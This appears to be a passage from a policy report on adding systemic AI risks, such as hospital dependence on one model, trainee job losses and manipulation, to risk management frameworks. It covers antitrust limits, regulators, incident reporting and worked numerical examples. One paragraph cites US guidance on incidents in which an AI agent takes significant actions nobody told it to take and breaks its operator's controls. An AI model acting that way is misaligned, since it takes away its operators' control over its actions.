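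Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's view that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition.

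Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby group, chose the panel, so the answers are informed opinions and not a survey of the profession. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct government regulation of AI because the major developers' incentives had not led them to put safety first.

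A third expert doubted that agencies or courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected this defence. Developers who agreed to delay releasing models on the grounds that competition was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

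Antitrust guidance on cooperation between competitors is scarce. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines in the last weeks of the previous administration without replacing them, as the think tank CEI complains. They are now working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Meanwhile, developers can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

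How much room developers have to cooperate probably depends on what they want to do. If they warn each other about a new attack, they can still compete on everything else, but an agreement to delay models restricts competition directly. An agreement between five companies to withdraw their accounting models to save trainees' jobs would be even harder to defend, because it would protect those jobs by keeping accounting more expensive. A waiver for safety conversations probably wouldn't cover it. A legislature could make that choice for everyone, and voters could hold it responsible.

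### What governments are able to do

Developers who ask for supervision may also hope to shape it in their favour. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of seeking safety rules that would shut out competitors, especially those that publish their models for anyone to use. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A rule can benefit large developers and still be worth having, so their motives don't settle whether it should be adopted. A better test is whether the rule would make sense if someone else had proposed it and whether small companies could afford to comply.

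Mehta suggests several protections against capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Officials would have to disclose private meetings with AI companies and wait before taking jobs at them, and the regulator would employ its own technical experts. The opposite danger is that a government misuses its power over developers, for instance to spy on them or to make them build in secret access. To limit this, Mehta would restrict what data the coordinator may collect and use, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the system expire unless legislators renew it.

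Many governments lack the expertise and legal powers for such supervision. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI systems and verifying companies' compliance. Gaps in emergency response and in sharing information across borders were especially clear. Some countries may have secret arrangements, so the assessment could understate their readiness.

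*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on their findings.

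Governments of countries without leading AI developers can still do a lot about systemic risks. They can ask hospitals which models they use, supervise trading and support trainees, wherever the developer is based. They have less influence over how a developer in California or Beijing trains its models. For that, Mehta proposes copying the Basel Committee, which agrees on common standards that each country applies through its own supervisors.

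International agreements on AI are much weaker. In June 2026 G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, and their cyber experts to share more information where appropriate. The passage Breeden quotes from their statement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Schwab and colleagues cite work by the think tank Chatham House, which argues that worldwide coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, partly because private companies hold the data on what models can do. Companies and governments may be able to share warnings about incidents sooner, because they can do so without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

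## Measures that revised frameworks could contain

Sharing warnings about incidents is also among the measures that experts rate most highly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 specialists judged how well each of 27 measures open to developers would reduce four systemic risks in the EU legal sense: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and discrimination.

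The table gives the share of experts who agreed that each measure would be effective, as a range from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how a developer tests its models | 63–83% |
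| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |
| Limits, set by a third party, that halt development | 51–78% |

Experts strongly supported incident reports for all four risks and, in their comments, especially valued them for weapons and critical infrastructure. They thought emergency drills were useful for sudden events but less so for slow ones, such as damage to democracy. Some also doubted that audits would catch slow changes. When limited to ten measures, almost two thirds of the experts included outside audits.

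These figures are opinions about ideal versions of the measures. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to imagine that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator oversaw them. Only a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, and few of those worked in industry. Small differences between the figures mean little, since four percentage points represent only three people.

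The survey is also a better guide to risks from weapons than to reduced hiring in jobs such as accounting. Uuk and colleagues did not invite specialists in labour markets or education. None of the 27 measures involves counting the hospitals that rely on a model or testing how large numbers of agents behave together.

### Nine candidates

The measures below target the links between organisations more directly. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions, but they usefully separate problems that nobody knows how to solve from agreed practices that people fail to carry out. Tests of many agents belong to the first group, while fallbacks and incident reports belong mostly to the second.

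| Measure | What it acts on | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of critical services that depend on each model | Correlated failure | Hospitals and other operators, software vendors, developers |
| Tested fallbacks and a second supplier | Correlated failure | Operators, suppliers and whoever pays |
| Staged release tied to social indicators | Job losses and other gradual changes | Competing developers, statistics offices |
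| Tests with many agents | Endogenous risk | Developers, financial regulators |
| Monitoring of reliance and manipulation | Lost skills, shared errors of judgement | Developers, employers, survey researchers |
| Shared incident reports | Faults that recur in different places | Developers, deployers, a body they trust |
| Joint exercises | Plans that conflict with one another | Operators, suppliers, emergency services |
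| Data access | Harm that no single company can see | Developers, researchers, privacy authorities |
| Triggers for handing over a risk | Risks without a single owner | Developers and an authority with the power to act |

### Dependence and fallbacks

A register of dependence would list which critical services use which model, including models inside another company's software. EU financial supervisors' registers of technology suppliers show that this is feasible. The register should also record what each service uses the model for and how long the service can manage without it, because a hospital that drafts letters with a model depends on it much less than one that sorts emergency patients with it. The authority would have to guard the register well, because attackers could use it to choose targets.

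A fallback is another way to do the work when the model fails, such as a paper checklist or a second supplier. In hospitals, fallbacks often exist only as written procedures. In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues published a study of 76 safety reports from periods when hospitals' electronic records were down. In 35 of them, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff did not follow it, and staff carried one out successfully in only 21. Failures are probably less common in general than in these reports, because people rarely file a safety report when everything goes well, but the findings are still a good reason to practise using fallbacks. Regular work without AI may also slow the loss of skill.

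A second supplier helps with outages if it uses a different cloud company, but helps less with shared errors. A safety measure can also be a source of risk itself, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write standards. For example, a backup that nobody has opened for a year may contain patient records that are a year out of date.

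Regulators can check fallbacks even if they have no power over developers. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examining how banks use AI, with sections on outside vendors and on keeping operations running.

### Watching for slow effects

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and adds more as it becomes confident that the model is safe. This works well for faults that appear within days. To detect effects on employment, the stages would have to last much longer, and the developer would have to choose the first users so that researchers could compare them with everyone else. Some experts in the survey suggested A/B testing models in use, which means giving different versions to different groups of users.

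Developers could measure how an AI product affects hiring by releasing it in some regions before others, though nobody has tried this with AI. Suppose a developer offers a bookkeeping agent in ten randomly chosen regions a year before ten others. If trainee hiring falls by 12% in the first group and by 4% in the second, the agent probably accounts for about eight percentage points of the first group's fall. Comparing regions is better than comparing firms because it also counts most of the trainees who lose out when a competing firm adopts AI. But half the regions would have to wait a year for a useful product. The comparison would also fail if other developers sold similar agents everywhere, so they would all have to follow the same timetable. Competition law might forbid them to agree on one unless a government required it.

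Monitoring reliance means measuring what people do when the AI is wrong or absent. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to check that staff are still paying attention. A hospital could similarly test doctors in training sessions by showing them old scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong AI suggestions. If the share of doctors who correct the suggestions falls from 80% to 60% in two years at most hospitals, the problem goes well beyond one careless department. The clinical study of tumour detection, which found a decline after three months, suggests that such changes are large enough to measure.

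Manipulation is harder to detect because a small effect on each person can matter across a whole population. If a chatbot with 100 million users moves one in every 100 of them from one side of a political question to the other, a million people change sides. To detect a shift from 50% to 51% reliably, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups, one using the chatbot and one not (assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). A large developer could easily run that experiment, but most universities could not.

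Revised frameworks could give outside researchers access to developers' data. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows approved researchers to request data from large platforms to study systemic risks, though the Commission's fine against X shows that companies may resist such requests. Chatbot conversations can be very private, so researchers should usually receive only totals, or send their analysis to the developer to run and get back only the results. To study the effects on accountants, for example, monthly counts of the bookkeeping jobs that customers hand over entirely to AI would be enough, if every developer counted them in the same way.

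### Rehearsing how others react

A developer can test its trading agent in a simulated market with copies of itself and with agents built on competitors' public models. It has to repeat the test, because identical set-ups can produce calm in one run and a bubble in the next. If a bubble occurs in one run out of five, a single run misses it 80% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

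1 − 0.8^14 = 0.956

Evidence that such tests predict real markets is weak because nobody has yet compared the two. A financial regulator could keep a collection of widely used agents and run the simulation whenever a major new model appears, so that developers would not have to guess what each other's customers do.

Joint exercises, such as the Bank of England's for banks and funds, test people's plans in much the same way. An exercise for hospitals might reveal that 30 of them planned to send their ambulances to the same neighbouring hospital. Realistic exercises are difficult to design for slow changes, as the experts in the survey also noted. For these, a ministry could at least ask accounting firms how many staff each expects to hire from competitors instead of training its own.

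### Reporting incidents and handing over a risk

Several experts compared AI incident reports to those in aviation. US pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976. They report to NASA, which can't punish them, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI developers have more to lose from a report than pilots do, because it could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, so they would probably need similar protection.

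In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary advice on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that organisations coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls, so it would not apply to an ordinary outage or a fall in hiring. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work.

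A report is of little use if nobody has to act on it, so revised frameworks could include triggers that set in advance when a company must hand a risk to a public authority. American banks have been subject to such triggers since 1991. Supervisors must restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls below set levels, and normally have to take it over within 90 days once its capital drops to 2% of its assets.

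The record of these rules is mixed. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office found that they had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. One reason was that a bank's capital tends to fall only after it has made its bad loans. A trigger for AI should therefore depend on an early sign, such as how many hospitals use a model and can't work without it, rather than on how many patients have died.

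The authority must also have the power to act. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone, which is a good reason to agree beforehand who takes over from whom.

### Pairing a danger with its safeguard

A risk indicator measures how large a danger has become, and a control indicator measures how well the safeguard against it works. A framework can pair them, so that a higher risk reading requires a higher control reading. For biological weapons, the risk indicator could be a model's score on a virology test, and the control indicator could be the share of dangerous requests that its filters stop. A company sets the required pairs to keep the remaining risk below its limit.

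The same method works for dependence. Suppose a country has 500 hospitals, and its health ministry decides that no single failure may leave more than 20 of them, or 4%, unable to sort emergency patients. Neighbouring hospitals can take in the patients of about that many. The risk indicator is the share of hospitals that use a given model. The control indicator is the share of those hospitals that pass a drill in which staff work without it. The minimum pass rate is:

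1 − 4% ÷ share of hospitals that use the model

| Share of hospitals using the model | Minimum pass rate in drills |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 60% | 93.3% |

A supplier can grow as long as its customers' fallbacks improve. This rule is easier to defend than a fixed cap on market share, which would treat well-prepared and badly prepared hospitals alike.

### A model in 40% of hospitals

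Suppose one developer's model sorts emergency patients in 200 of these 500 hospitals (all numbers in this example are invented). The developer could go through the five stages of risk management as follows.

In the planning stage, the developer considers emergency care across the whole country, not just its own product. Ziosi and colleagues give the example safety goal "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The ministry's limit of 20 hospitals is less ambitious but measurable. The developer also decides who is responsible. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the European Commission, covers four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The board could have oversight, the head of the hospital business could own the risk, a separate risk team could monitor it, and internal auditors could check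 the drill results.

During identification, the developer finds that its customer list is misleading because it sells directly to only 75 hospitals. The other 125, which appear only in the national register, use the model through companies that sell patient-record software. The developer lists two main dangers: an outage and a hidden error that affects every hospital.

For the analysis, 40 randomly chosen hospitals hold a drill, with the AI running in the background in case something goes wrong. Of these, 28 (70%) pass. An outage would therefore leave about 60 of the 200 hospitals (30%) without a working method. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 36 to 91.

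The evaluation is simple because even 36 exceeds the limit of 20. At a share of 40%, the table requires a pass rate of 90%.

To mitigate the risk, the developer first stops accepting new hospitals in the country while more than 20 lack a working method, as it promised in advance. It also pays for training, supplies a simple checklist that works offline, and sends each update to ten hospitals one week before the others. Six months later, 92% of hospitals pass and about 16 still lack a working method.

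If the number had still been above 20 after six months, or had exceeded 100 at any time, the health regulator would have taken over. By then, the developer would have done most of what it could, because it can't force hospitals to hold drills. The regulator could require drills, stop any supplier from signing new contracts, and arrange for hospitals in other regions to help.

The regulator also has to check the combined risk across developers, which no single developer can see. Suppose a second developer's model runs in another 150 hospitals, of which 90% pass their drills. An outage of that model would leave 15 hospitals without a working method, which is also within the limit. But if both models run on the same cloud service, one failure there could leave 31 hospitals without a working method, which is above the country's limit even though each company has kept its promise.

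Drills do not help with the hidden error, because the model keeps running. Suppose it gives one patient in 500 too low a priority, and each hospital asks a senior doctor to check one random patient a day. A single hospital would find one of these errors about once every 500 days and would probably dismiss it. If all 200 hospitals pooled their results, they would find about 12 a month, which might be enough to notice that most of the patients had the same kind of chest pain.

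### Preparing society for failures

Because even good safeguards will sometimes fail, Bengio and colleagues discuss societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The hospitals' checklists are a small-scale example of resilience.

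Resilience partly answers what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Being able to work without AI for a day helps a hospital whether a cyberattack, a bad update or a storm causes the outage, so nobody has to predict which will come first. Resilience also does not require developers to agree with one another or slow down.

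Resilience measures may leave other people paying for the developer's risks. If taxpayers fund every hospital's drills, the supplier has less reason to make its system reliable. A charge on suppliers that rises with the number of hospitals at risk would reduce this problem. It is also easier to plan for an outage than for the loss of a profession's training posts. The best preparation for that loss may be to keep training more people than employers currently want.

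### Where the revisions stand

The institutions behind three of the main documents have work under way that could add such measures. NIST's is probably the furthest advanced. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, for public comment. US agencies now often write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

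Removing misinformation from the framework would make it less useful for addressing manipulation in particular. But NIST is also planning a guide to AI for operators of critical infrastructure, according to the web page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST published a concept note in April 2026. The guide would be a natural place for registers of dependence and for drills, because operators would have to keep the registers and run the drills.

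ISO began revising ISO 31000 in October 2024. The revision had reached a committee draft by March 2026, when ISO recorded the end of the comment period. A wider vote of national members was still to come. The same ISO committee has a separate group on "Societal risk management". The standard now deals with the risks that organisations face. A small change that also asked them to consider the risks they help create for others could matter a good deal.

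Recent work on the EU Code has focused more on implementing it than on revising it. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that signatories discussed the Code's safety chapter with the AI Office in July 2026. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first update would come in mid-2027. The Code already mentions failures in critical sectors, so the AI Office could issue guidance before then on how to count dependent hospitals.

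Writers of standards could start from the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, who put it in the public domain so that others can copy its text directly into standards. They mark the measures that are still experimental but do not recommend when to use any of the measures, so the writers of standards would still have to choose limits and triggers.

### Could anyone enforce this?

One objection is that companies would sign up to such measures and then ignore them, and recent promises give this view some support. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as continued self-regulation. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and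 promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the call lacks effective enforcement.

Promises are easier to enforce when outsiders can tell whether a company has kept them. An auditor can check how many hospitals passed a drill, but can't easily check whether a developer has "considered the effects on society". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the White House agreement have since set a date of 31 December for hiring outside auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

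Some measures don't depend on the developer's goodwill. Health regulators can require hospitals to report which models they use. A public hospital can require drills and staged updates in its purchase contract, which a court can enforce under existing law. Staged release for social reasons and monitoring for manipulation are much harder to enforce, because the developer holds the data and benefits from a reassuring result. These measures would probably need a new law.

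### Would it distract from the worst risks?

The other objection is that a company that worries about risks to hospitals and accountants' jobs will pay less attention to biological weapons. This is a strong argument against an employment threshold that can stop a release. It is weaker against the hospital measures, which mostly need operations staff rather than the specialists who test for dangerous biology. But every new indicator takes some of a board's limited time, so a framework with two or three such indicators would be easier to manage than one with fifty.

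Some measures against systemic risks also help against catastrophic misuse. The experts considered incident reports useful for risks from weapons as well as risks to infrastructure, and a hospital that has practised working without its computers is better prepared for a cyberattack. A developer worried that systemic risks will distract from catastrophic misuse could start with these measures.

One expert in the survey warned of a more practical danger, that badly managed incident reports could overwhelm the people who read them. If a reporting channel receives 5,000 complaints a week about wrong answers, its staff may overlook a report of a stolen model. Separate channels for urgent and routine reports would reduce that danger, provided someone also checks the routine ones for patterns, such as the same mistake about chest pain at a dozen hospitals.
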